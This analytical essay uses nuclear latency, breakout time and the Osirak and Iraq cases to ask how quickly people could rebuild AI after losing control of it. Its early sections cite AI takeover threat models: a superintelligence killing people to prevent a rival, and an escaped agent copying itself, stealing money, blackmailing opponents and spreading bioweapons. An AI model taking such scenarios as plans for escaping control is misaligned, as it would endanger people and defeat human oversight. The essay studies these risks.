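# Nuclear latency and breakout time as an analogy for rebuilding AI after loss of control

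## Could people rebuild AI after losing control of it

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to make them. Analysts often express it as the number of weeks or months the state would need to make a bomb after deciding to. Governments and researchers have spent decades estimating that time for particular countries and working out how it changes after someone bombs, sabotages or dismantles the programme. A similar question is how quickly people could rebuild artificial intelligence after losing control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. Some people might survive this with the knowledge, chips or stored models they would need to build another AI. How quickly they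 could build it would matter to them and to the AI that had escaped their control.

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives two reasons why a superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, might kill people even if it were indifferent to them. It could use the energy and matter they are made of, and it would have a reason to stop them from building a rival. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another if left alone, and the second could threaten the first even if people themselves could not. Soares thinks killing them would probably be easier for the first superintelligence than hardening everything it owns against an unknown rival, and much easier than watching everyone closely enough to catch an attempt they were trying to hide. *The Problem* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit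 where Soares works, also argues that people could threaten such an AI "by building a second ASI with a different set of goals" (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). Other researchers dispute that the threat would be large enough to give the AI a reason to kill people.

Both versions rest on the premise that people could rebuild AI, without much detail on how long it would take, what equipment it would require, or whether anyone would notice. If the work needed ten years and a chip factory visible from orbit, an AI could monitor only chip factories and ignore everything else people did. Soares's doubts about monitoring would look much stronger if the work could be done in a basement in six months. Nuclear history is relevant here because it includes both people who tried to rebuild and inspectors who tried to catch them.

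### Three situations after a loss of control

"Losing control" covers very different states of the world, and a nuclear case that fits one of them can mislead about another.

The mildest case is a shutdown, in which people lose control for a while and then manage to switch the AI off. Governments still function, most of the chips still exist, and somebody probably has a copy of the model. People must then decide whether to build again, and those who decide against it need a way to stop those who decide in favour. MIRI's proposal for an "off switch" applies to this case. Governments would identify who is doing advanced AI work, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who gives the order to stop. The nuclear counterpart is a country under negotiated limits with inspectors inside its plants, as Iran was under the 2015 nuclear deal. Plans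 to base an AI pause on breakout time (the time from a decision to go ahead to a system at some stated danger threshold) suit few cases besides a shutdown, because they depend on governments that can count chips and punish cheats. Virtual arsenals, in which states give up assembled weapons but keep the ability to remake them, also depend on governments that can monitor and enforce limits.

Under partial control, the AI holds some data centres, some money and perhaps factories or robots, and people hold the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes one way this could happen: someone releases a capable AI agent without safeguards, and it copies itself into scattered data centres, steals money online as North Korea has done, and blackmails or manipulates its opponents. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that even AIs of human ability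 could win by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. Under partial control, a second AI would be a weapon in an ongoing conflict, and each side could attack the places where the other was building. The closest nuclear cases are the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and the sabotage and air strikes against Iran, where the attacker could wreck buildings but did not run the country. Threats between states to attack each other's data centres are similar, although the opponents are human. If the ability to rebuild can deter an AI at all, it would be under partial control, because deterrence needs an opponent that still has something to lose and cannot simply remove the threat.

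Under near-total control, the AI holds almost all power, and people survive because it tolerates them or has not yet dealt with them. It controls industry, communications and satellites, while people have only their knowledge and whatever they managed to hide. The nearest precedent is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, a defeated country under sanctions whose scientists kept their knowledge while foreign inspectors searched for the equipment. The comparison is loose, because Iraq kept a government, an army and oil, and its inspectors were a modest number of people who could not work around the clock. Evidence on how weapons know-how survives or decays is relevant to all three situations, but most of all to this one, because knowledge might be nearly all the survivors had left.

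Soares's argument may not apply equally well to partial and near-total control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares, thought that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, while a very powerful AI could keep people harmless with very little effort.

One situation can also turn into another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI takes over robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and then re-establishes infrastructure under its own control over a period that could far exceed a human lifetime. The AI would have beaten its opponents before it had a working economy. Both sides would be rebuilding for some years, and we would have to compare the survivors' breakout time with the AI's.

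### From ore to a bomb, from chips to a model

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Getting this material is usually the hardest part of building a weapon, and there are two ways to make it.

The first route goes through enrichment. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, gives the proportions as 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. The steps before enrichment are ordinary heavy industry. Miners dig the ore, mills grind and process it into a powder, and a chemical plant turns the powder into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Power reactors mostly run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to the US Nuclear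 Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts weapons uranium at 90 per cent or more.

Most modern plants separate the isotopes with centrifuges. Each centrifuge has a tall cylinder, or rotor, that holds the gas and spins inside a vacuum casing. The spin throws the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. The two isotopes differ in weight by only about 1 per cent, so operators pipe the enriched gas through long chains of centrifuges called cascades. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), a proposal for an AI pause, explains that rotors turn at 50,000 to 100,000 revolutions a minute. Ordinary metal would fly apart at that speed, so export controls cover special steels and carbon fibre as well as uranium.

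Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If the plant loses none of them, its cascades have to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach the 4 per cent used in reactor fuel, and about 167 more to reach weapons-grade uranium at 90 per cent. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore already removed most of the uranium-238 it would need to remove to make material for a bomb.

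The other way to get fissile material is to make plutonium, which doesn't require enriching uranium to weapons grade. Inside a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Technicians then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. They have to work behind heavy shielding because used fuel is intensely radioactive. Whether they use enriched uranium or plutonium, weapon designers still have to shape the metal, surround it with a device that sets off the chain reaction at the right moment, and fit the weapon to a missile or an aircraft.

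A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, also comes at the end of a long industrial chain. The chain starts with specialised chips. Making the most advanced ones requires lithography machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds these machines. Developers install thousands of chips in data centres, with power, cooling and fast connections between them. The resulting processing power is called compute. Chips play roughly the same role in this chain as uranium does in the nuclear chain, though the analogy is far from exact.

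Training turns compute into a model. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Early in training the weights are useless. The training program gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode a great deal about language, code and the world. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out tasks. The result is a file of numbers, also called the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

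Rebuilding a leading AI system would take a lot of computing power and money. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about the most a leading AI chip of the early 2020s could do, would need some 3,000 years for that, and ten thousand of them at full speed would need about four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and specialised staff. It also attributes recent gains more to the later stages of training, and to extra compute while the model is answering, than to making models bigger. Anyone rebuilding AI would therefore need chips after training as well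 as during it.

In both cases, the work remaining depends heavily on what people already have. A state with highly enriched uranium can skip mining and most of the enrichment. Survivors with a copy of a model's weights could skip training and would need only enough chips and electricity to run it. But the weights could pose a problem that uranium does not. If they belong to the AI that escaped control, running them may just produce another instance with the same aims, whereas MIRI's version of the threat needs a second AI with different goals. Survivors would have to retrain the copied model, use an older and weaker one, or start again. They would also have to get the AI's goals right this time, or at least give it goals that conflict with those of the escaped AI.

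### Earlier comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and government officials regularly compare AI with nuclear weapons, most often citing the Manhattan Project and Cold War deterrence. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed scholarly uses of the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that uses nuclear history, theory or institutions to discuss AI governance, and included 43 works.

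Some of these works look back to the years around 1945. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project discusses at length how Soviet spies got its secrets out, and concludes that an AI project with the same security would leak key ideas at a similar rate. Such leaks would help survivors rebuild AI, because the more an idea has leaked, the harder it is to destroy. Another group deals with rivalry between states. Hatz includes in this group the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because the others could sabotage it. A third group looks for models of international institutions, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also draws on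 past arms control agreements for a treaty to halt development. The remaining works take lessons for domestic AI regulation from the safety and liability rules for nuclear power.

Critics of the nuclear analogy can point out that AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies a vocabulary for strategy, shows what failed, and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. That seems right for the uses she reviews, but it is less of a defence for breakout time. Analysts estimate breakout time by counting machines and material and working out how fast the machines can process the material. Using the same method for AI requires inputs that analysts can count and a production process that behaves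 predictably, so the two technologies do have to be similar in these respects. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, but breakout time depends on the physics, or whatever plays that part in AI.

Two works from 2026 apply the timing concepts to AI. *AI Breakout Time* proposes setting the limits of a pause so that a cheater would need years to reach dangerous capabilities, on the model of the Iran deal. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, recommend "AI latency" for Europe. Their example is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium but no bomb. They argue that Europe need not build its own frontier model but should be able to produce a "good enough" one quickly if somebody cut off its access. To do so,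 it would keep open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), people who know how to adapt them, shared compute, good data and an agreed trigger for starting.

That list is about as close as the literature comes to an inventory of what survivors would need, but it assumes universities, budgets and a working power grid. Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate that even with those, Europe would need $300 billion and ten years to build a fully independent digital industry, which covers much more than AI. None of Hatz's four areas is about people rebuilding AI under an AI that has already defeated them, and the two newer proposals are about governments dealing with other governments. Applying latency and breakout time to survivors of a takeover is largely new, and has to rely on inference from cases in which both the rebuilder and the watcher were human.

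## Nuclear latency and breakout time, and how they are measured

Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines nuclear latency as how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, starting from its current expertise and technology. The term can be confusing because Sagan and many others say a country has a high degree of latency when it could build a bomb soon, while engineers who treat latency strictly as a duration say that a new enrichment plant reduces it, since the country could then build a bomb sooner.

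Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote partly to correct exaggerated claims about how many countries could build nuclear weapons. He argues that no country can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, however good its physicists are. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, so if they also had the fissile material, the world was relying on their good intentions. Others repeated the number without that condition. Greenpeace said in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months, and in 2007 the Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability". According to Sagan, most of the 40 had neither the fissile material nor a plant to produce it.

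Political scientists had made a similar mistake with more elaborate methods. Stephen Meyer scored countries on indicators such as steel production, electricity supply and experience with a research reactor, and found 34 with latent capability in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the scores, assumed that any country could buy uranium, and counted 48 for 1992. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the indicators in 2007, and their scores put Trinidad and Tobago ahead of North Korea in 2001, when North Korea had already separated plutonium and was five years from its first test. They also gave South Africa less than a full score, although it had built six bombs in the 1980s and still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

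Sagan thinks such scores come closer to measuring self-sufficiency, meaning whether a country could eventually build a bomb with no outside help. He adds that no country ever has, since even the American and Soviet programmes drew on foreign scientists or spies. People trying to rebuild AI under a hostile AI might get no outside help, so they would have to ask whether they could do it alone as well as how long it would take.

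### Plants, years and intentions

One response to Sagan's criticism is to count the plants that can make fissile material. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) did this in *Almost nuclear* for 1939 to 2012 and found 31 countries that had developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs, 10 of which went on to acquire them. Their dataset covers 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants and records when each one ran, how large it was, and whether the state built it in secret. A single plant of any size puts a country on the list, so Yugoslavia, which could make only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, appears alongside Japan. Other researchers can check the list and set stricter criteria, but it doesn't show how many months any of the 31 countries would have needed to build a bomb.

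Estimating how long a country would take to build nuclear weapons requires many more assumptions. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues sorted countries without the bomb into three groups. They allowed one year for countries with access to fissile material, four years for those with a reactor but no separated plutonium, and at least six for those with no nuclear industry. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues divided the job into 196 tasks. They estimated that making six weapons from processed uranium ore would take at least six and a half years at a normal pace and about five in a crash programme. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory looked at what countries had done in practice. Of 18 that took an interest in centrifuges, 7 produced material, and the average time to significant quantities was 14 years.

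Sagan criticises all three. The first two generalise from American experience. Both assume American competence, which makes the estimates too short for many countries. Harney's also assumes careful testing, as in the United States, which tends to make it too long. The historical averages mix rich industrial states with poor ones and include decades when export controls were weaker. He concludes that a general measure of latency is probably impossible, because two countries at the same technical level can take quite different times to reach a bomb.

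Sweeney's *Nuclear Weapons Latency* (2014), a nuclear engineering dissertation at Texas A&M University, uses simulation to account for the uncertainty. The program represents the routes to a deliverable weapon as a network of tasks with uncertain durations, and produces a range of possible times and their average. Sweeney applied it to the Manhattan Project and to the Pakistani and South African programmes. The results for Pakistan suggested that A.Q. Khan, the scientist later notorious for selling centrifuge technology abroad, changed the country's route to a weapon but may have made little difference to how long it took. Sweeney also includes the state's motivations and intentions in the definition of latency, so the estimate depends partly on political judgement.

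It seems cleaner to keep intentions separate from latency. Nuclear hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping the option to build weapons fairly quickly without building them. A country can be latent without hedging. Germany, for example, is a partner in the European enrichment company URENCO, but Ford (2024), a former US State Department official, sees little reason to worry about Germany in his speech *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*. Some governments are undecided or divided, which Sagan describes with Itty Abraham's phrase "nuclear ambivalence". Inspectors can count centrifuges, but finding out whether a government is hedging takes documents, informants or guesswork.

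These measures can diverge widely, as they do for Japan. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) describes Japan's uranium enrichment and its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which put it on any list of latent states. Japan also has tonnes of separated plutonium, according to Ford. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so one tonne is enough for about 125. Japan has therefore already done what is usually the hardest part of making a bomb, which is obtaining the fissile material. Wohlstetter's team put Japan in the one-year group in 1977, and outside observers have often estimated six months to a year since then. However, an internal Japanese government study, done after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, reportedly estimated three to five years.

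Both estimates could be right. The Japanese study was about a response to North Korea, which required building a breeder reactor, expanding the reprocessing plant and making a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. A first crude device would need much less. Sagan's lesson that a latency estimate needs a stated end point as well as a starting point also applies to AI. A model that could help survivors run a power grid is a different end point from one that could threaten the AI in charge, and the two might be years apart.

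Whether Japan is hedging is harder to settle, because its plants would look the same either way. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, holds that Japan has no intention of developing nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors monitor its stocks. Some scholars suspect that Japan built the plants partly to keep the option open, and Ford hopes that the option makes China more cautious.

### Breakout, sneak-out and weaponisation

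Breakout time is shorter than latency and runs from a country's decision to go ahead until it has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, counts from a little later, when production of weapons-grade uranium begins, which excludes the time needed to prepare the plant. Neither definition includes the time needed to make the weapon itself. If we count plutonium from power reactors as bomb material, as the IAEA does, Japan's breakout time is close to zero.

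"Breakout" also describes a way of cheating, in which a state races to make the material in plants it has declared to inspectors and hopes to finish before anyone stops it. In a "sneak-out", the state makes the material in hidden facilities. Samore, a specialist on Iran's nuclear programme at Brandeis University, adds "creep out", in which the state expands its declared plants gradually and under inspection, so its breakout time shrinks without any single step large enough to provoke an attack.

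Analysts cannot calculate a sneak-out time the way they calculate a breakout time, because the calculation starts from the number of machines and the stock of uranium, which the state is hiding. They would also have to include the time needed to build the secret plant. Samore thinks this would take Iran years and that foreign intelligence agencies would very probably find the plant before it started up. A short breakout time at the declared sites is therefore a poor guide to how soon a state could finish enriching at a hidden one, unless the state can smuggle enriched uranium from the declared sites to the hidden plant.

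Weaponisation time is the time a state then needs to turn weapons-grade material into a usable weapon. Estimates are vague. Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* gives a range of a month to a year for Iran. Samore reports an Israeli intelligence officer's view that it could take as long as two years, although a device for a test might take less than one. The estimates differ partly because they use different end points, as with Japan, and partly because a state can build and test the non-nuclear parts before it has any fissile material. Adding weaponisation time to breakout time can therefore overstate the total.

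The IAEA needs fixed numbers to plan its inspections, whatever a particular state intends. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). At 90 per cent enrichment, nearly 28 kilograms of uranium contain that much uranium-235. Many breakout estimates, including Samore's, use 25 kilograms of the enriched uranium itself, which reduces the enrichment work by about a tenth.

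Some experts argue that a bomb could be made with less than a significant quantity. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepts this but doubts that it matters much for a first bomb, because a government that had risked so much to get one would want to be sure it worked.

The glossary also estimates conversion times, or how long a state would need to turn different materials into finished metal bomb parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium would take 7 to 10 days if it is already metal, and one to three weeks if it is in oxides, other compounds or scrap. Material still inside used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235 would take three to twelve months. These times exclude transporting the material and assembling the weapon. They are short because the IAEA assumes that the state has already built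 every facility it needs, tested the processes and assembled the non-nuclear parts. They would badly understate weaponisation time for a state that had not made these preparations.

### Calculating the work

Breakout estimates for uranium are based on calculations of the work needed to separate its isotopes, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU). One SWU is one kilogram of separative work. According to an MIT course note, the cost of an enrichment job is directly proportional to the number of SWU it requires. That number depends on how much uranium goes in and comes out and how enriched it is, not on the type of machine.

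An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called feed, and produces two streams, the enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails. Write F, P and T for the masses of feed, product and tails, and x_F, x_P and x_T for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. If no uranium is lost, the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must both balance, which gives:

F / P = (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P

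Each stream then gets a value per kilogram according to how well sorted it is:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero when the two isotopes are present in equal amounts and rises without limit as the uranium approaches pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. It needs 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218.2 kilograms of feed and discards 217.2 kilograms. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so the work is:

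1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

Now suppose that the plant starts with 60 per cent uranium and the operators accept tails of 20 per cent. They need 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 kilograms of feed and have 0.75 kilograms left over. With V(0.6) = 0.081 and V(0.2) = 0.832, the work is:

1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081) ≈ 2.2 SWU

The second job takes less than one-eightieth of the work, and a small part of the difference comes from the tails. Stripping the 60 per cent feed down to 0.3 per cent would raise the work to 4.5 SWU but cut the feed to 1.5 kilograms, so operators with plenty of feed and little time would choose the richer tails. Holding the tails at 0.3 per cent throughout makes it easier to see how much of the work has already been done in producing a stockpile.

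| Starting uranium | Feed for 1 kg at 90% | SWU already done | SWU remaining | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 218.2 kg | 0 | 192.9 | 0% |
| 5% | 19.1 kg | 137.4 | 55.6 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174.5 | 18.5 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188.4 | 4.5 | 98% |

Holdren calculates almost the same shares of the work at 5 and 60 per cent enrichment, for a slightly purer product. Most of the work is done early because most of the uranium-238 is removed then. Going from 5 to 90 per cent takes more successive centrifuge stages than reaching 5 per cent, but each handles far less gas.

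Dividing the work by a plant's yearly capacity gives the time needed. The 2015 agreement left Iran with a capacity of about 5,000 SWU a year, from 5,060 old centrifuges that Brookings credits with one SWU a year each. A plant of that capacity would take 13 months to make a significant quantity at 90 per cent from natural uranium. It would take under four months from 5 per cent uranium, and four or five days from 60 per cent uranium with 20 per cent tails.

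Real operators would be slower than this. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) lists several things analysts have to guess: how quickly the state could rearrange its centrifuges for higher enrichment, how many would break, how fast it could install more, and how much uranium it would waste. Two competent analysts using the same inspection report can therefore produce estimates that differ by months.

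### The one-year target

A breakout time is useful to governments only if they can compare it with the time they would need to stop the breakout. The standard IAEA safeguards agreement aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Timely detection means noticing a violation early enough to stop it. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how an advisory group first put numbers on these terms in 1977. By 2005 the agency's goal was to detect diversion within a month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for material in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

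Cochran argues that these goals are not timely. By the IAEA's own estimate, a well-prepared state could turn stolen metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so inspectors who met the one-month goal might still arrive three weeks late. Even detection within days would leave too little time for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would have to report to its Board of Governors, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before anyone applied pressure. The IAEA had set its detection goals to roughly match the time a state needs to make bomb parts, which left almost no time to respond.

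The American negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran allowed for the response as well. Their target followed a simple rule:

breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

Heinonen and Henderson report in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* that the US government reasoned a full year would be enough to detect a violation and take diplomatic or military action. Iran's breakout time was then two or three months. Moniz, the US energy secretary who helped negotiate the nuclear deal with Iran, writes that the deal extended breakout time to at least a year for the first ten years.

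Under this rule, governments can gain safety by lengthening breakout time or shortening detection time, and the agreement did both. It limited Iran's working centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, and it gave inspectors more access. Critics complained that Iran would keep about 14,000 spare centrifuges in storage. Brookings replies that Iran had never installed many more than 6,000 in a year, that carelessly installed machines break, and that inspectors could hardly miss an attempt to install them all. The one-year estimate therefore depended partly on monitoring.

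Whether a year would have been enough depends on what counts as detection. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* points out that American agencies would have to validate the first sign of a violation, and that months might pass before the director of national intelligence was confident enough to take a case for action to the president. Suppose that inspectors notice something after one month, the agencies take four months to be sure, and allied governments take three to agree on a response. That leaves four months, which is plenty of time for air strikes but not much for a diplomatic response such as sanctions.

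The rule also sets the deadline at the point where the state has the material but not yet a bomb. One reason to set it this early is that enrichment happens in large plants at known locations. Samore expects that Iran would move the finished uranium to secret places as soon as it could, and an attacker would then have to find it. The Arms Control Association agrees that later stages are easier to hide, but it still sees time to intervene during them and worries that governments will use such an early deadline to justify a military strike.

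Survivors of an AI takeover would instead need a breakout time shorter than the time the AI took to detect them and respond. Most of the delays in the Iranian example come from people checking evidence and persuading one another, and a single AI with good surveillance might have hardly any such delays.

### What one number leaves out

Much of the criticism of breakout time is about the number of bombs it assumes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that a country which wants to be reasonably certain of a working weapon needs material for several, because the first test may fail. The institute thinks even three bombs' worth would have been a gamble for Iran. The effective breakout time is then longer than the published figure and depends on how certain the government wants to be. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding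 Breakout Calculations* also considers it very unlikely that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for one untested weapon. Brookings adds that a state with one crude bomb is in the most dangerous position, since its enemies have a reason to attack and it has no secure means of striking back.

We also can't multiply the published breakout time by the number of bombs. The first bomb's worth of material uses up the most highly enriched feed, so the second can take much longer. A state might have a breakout time of weeks and still need many months to make enough material for a small arsenal, and everyone would know what it was doing during that time.

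The usual breakout estimate overstates the danger on these points, but it can also greatly understate it because it covers only the plants that analysts know about. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, reviews the six countries that the IAEA had found violating their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six hid activities they should have reported, and none tried to divert declared material while inspectors were watching it. Acton would therefore have compromised on the number of centrifuges in return for more intrusive inspections, including environmental samples from any publicly accessible place and interviews with Iranian scientists without minders.

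Hidden enrichment plants can be small. Cochran quotes an estimate by Marvin Miller, who reviewed the proliferation risks of centrifuges, that a plant able to make 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent a year would occupy about 500 square metres, roughly two tennis courts, and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Very little gas would leak out, because the centrifuges run under vacuum and a leak mostly lets air in. The plant could be smaller still if its operators started with low-enriched uranium diverted from a declared plant.

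Acton's history is good evidence that states prefer to cheat in secret, but weaker evidence that breakout limits are unimportant. He thinks states hide their work because the IAEA is so good at watching what they declare. If so, open breakouts are rare partly because monitoring works, and states might try them more often if governments relaxed it. North Korea's case also looks much like an open breakout. It expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty, and then extracted plutonium from fuel they had been monitoring. Survivors under a hostile AI, though, would have to work in secret, because the AI could stop any project they declared. The estimates that matter to them are therefore those for secret programs, which are the ones nuclear analysts are worst at making.

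Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months. According to the Arms Control Association, the US State Department judged in the same period that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. If governments had ranked countries by breakout time alone, Japan would have seemed a more urgent concern than Iran for decades.

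Political will affects how fast the work goes as well as whether it starts. Sagan gives the example of Egypt in the 1960s, where President Nasser began a nuclear weapons programme but gave it little money or priority, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival. The Manhattan Project was urgent because of the war, and estimates based on it assume that other governments would be as united and as hurried. Survivors who feared for their lives would presumably work faster than Nasser's scientists, if they could agree to build another AI.

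## Iraq's nuclear programme after bombing and disarmament

Foreign powers wrecked Iraq's nuclear programme twice under Saddam Hussein. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad, and Iraq then built a much larger programme in secret. In the 1991 Gulf War an American-led coalition bombed most of that programme. UN inspectors took apart much of what remained, and Iraq never restarted it. Saddam wanted a bomb both times, so the outcomes probably differed because of what happened after the bombing.

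### How much time the Osirak strike bought

Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor that was much less suited to producing it, according to Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. To get plutonium from this reactor, Iraqi technicians would have had to put extra uranium in or around the core, then remove and reprocess it, without French staff or IAEA inspectors noticing. Israel destroyed the reactor before it ever ran.

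Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel claimed its strike on Osirak had set Iraq back by at least a decade. The former prime minister Ehud Barak later put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, argued that the delay was just long enough to leave Saddam without a bomb in the 1991 war, and that the sanctions and inspections that followed stopped him for good. Israel National News quotes the Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam, who thought that without the strike Iraq would probably have had a weapon before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the strike the best argued. Tamsett argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it could not master in time.

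These arguments depend on how much plutonium Osirak could have made, and the estimates differ by a factor of 25. All but one of the estimates below come from Reiter. The last column shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 8 kilograms, the IAEA's figure for roughly one bomb, if nobody had detected the work.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
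| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraqi teams, according to the Arms Control Association | 5–7 kg | 14–19 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 4 months |

The Arms Control Association adds that the Iraqis believed they could evade the safeguards by removing the extra uranium before each inspection and defeating the cameras. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, and Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist, made a similar claim in 1998. But Hamza is a poor witness, because Albright later concluded that Hamza had exaggerated his experiences in Iraq, and Hamza conceded in 2003 that it was difficult to cheat with that reactor.

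Reiter thinks cheating would have been close to impossible. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, while French technicians on site filed daily reports. It would also have used more fuel than ordinary research needed, and France, the supplier, would have noticed and cut Iraq off. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes US government documents suggesting that the Europeans building the reactor had already contained Iraq's ambitions. Plutonium alone would also not have been enough, because by 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not solved several problems of weapon design, including the explosive lenses that compress the core. They would have faced most of these problems with either plutonium or enriched uranium.

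Reiter is convincing about the reactor itself, but less so about what Iraq would have done once it found that it could not cheat at the reactor. He accepts that Saddam might have turned to secret enrichment anyway, and argues only that this would probably have happened later.

### The secret programme of the 1980s

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that the strike set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. According to USC Dornsife, the article draws on interviews with several of the scientists and calls the effort before the attack "both directionless and disorganized". She wrote in a 2010 piece that Iraq had no organisation, staff or funding dedicated to acquiring a bomb before June 1981 (quoted in Media Matters, *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify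 Pre-Emptive Strike*, 2011). By September it had set up a secret programme with all three and a clear mandate from Saddam.

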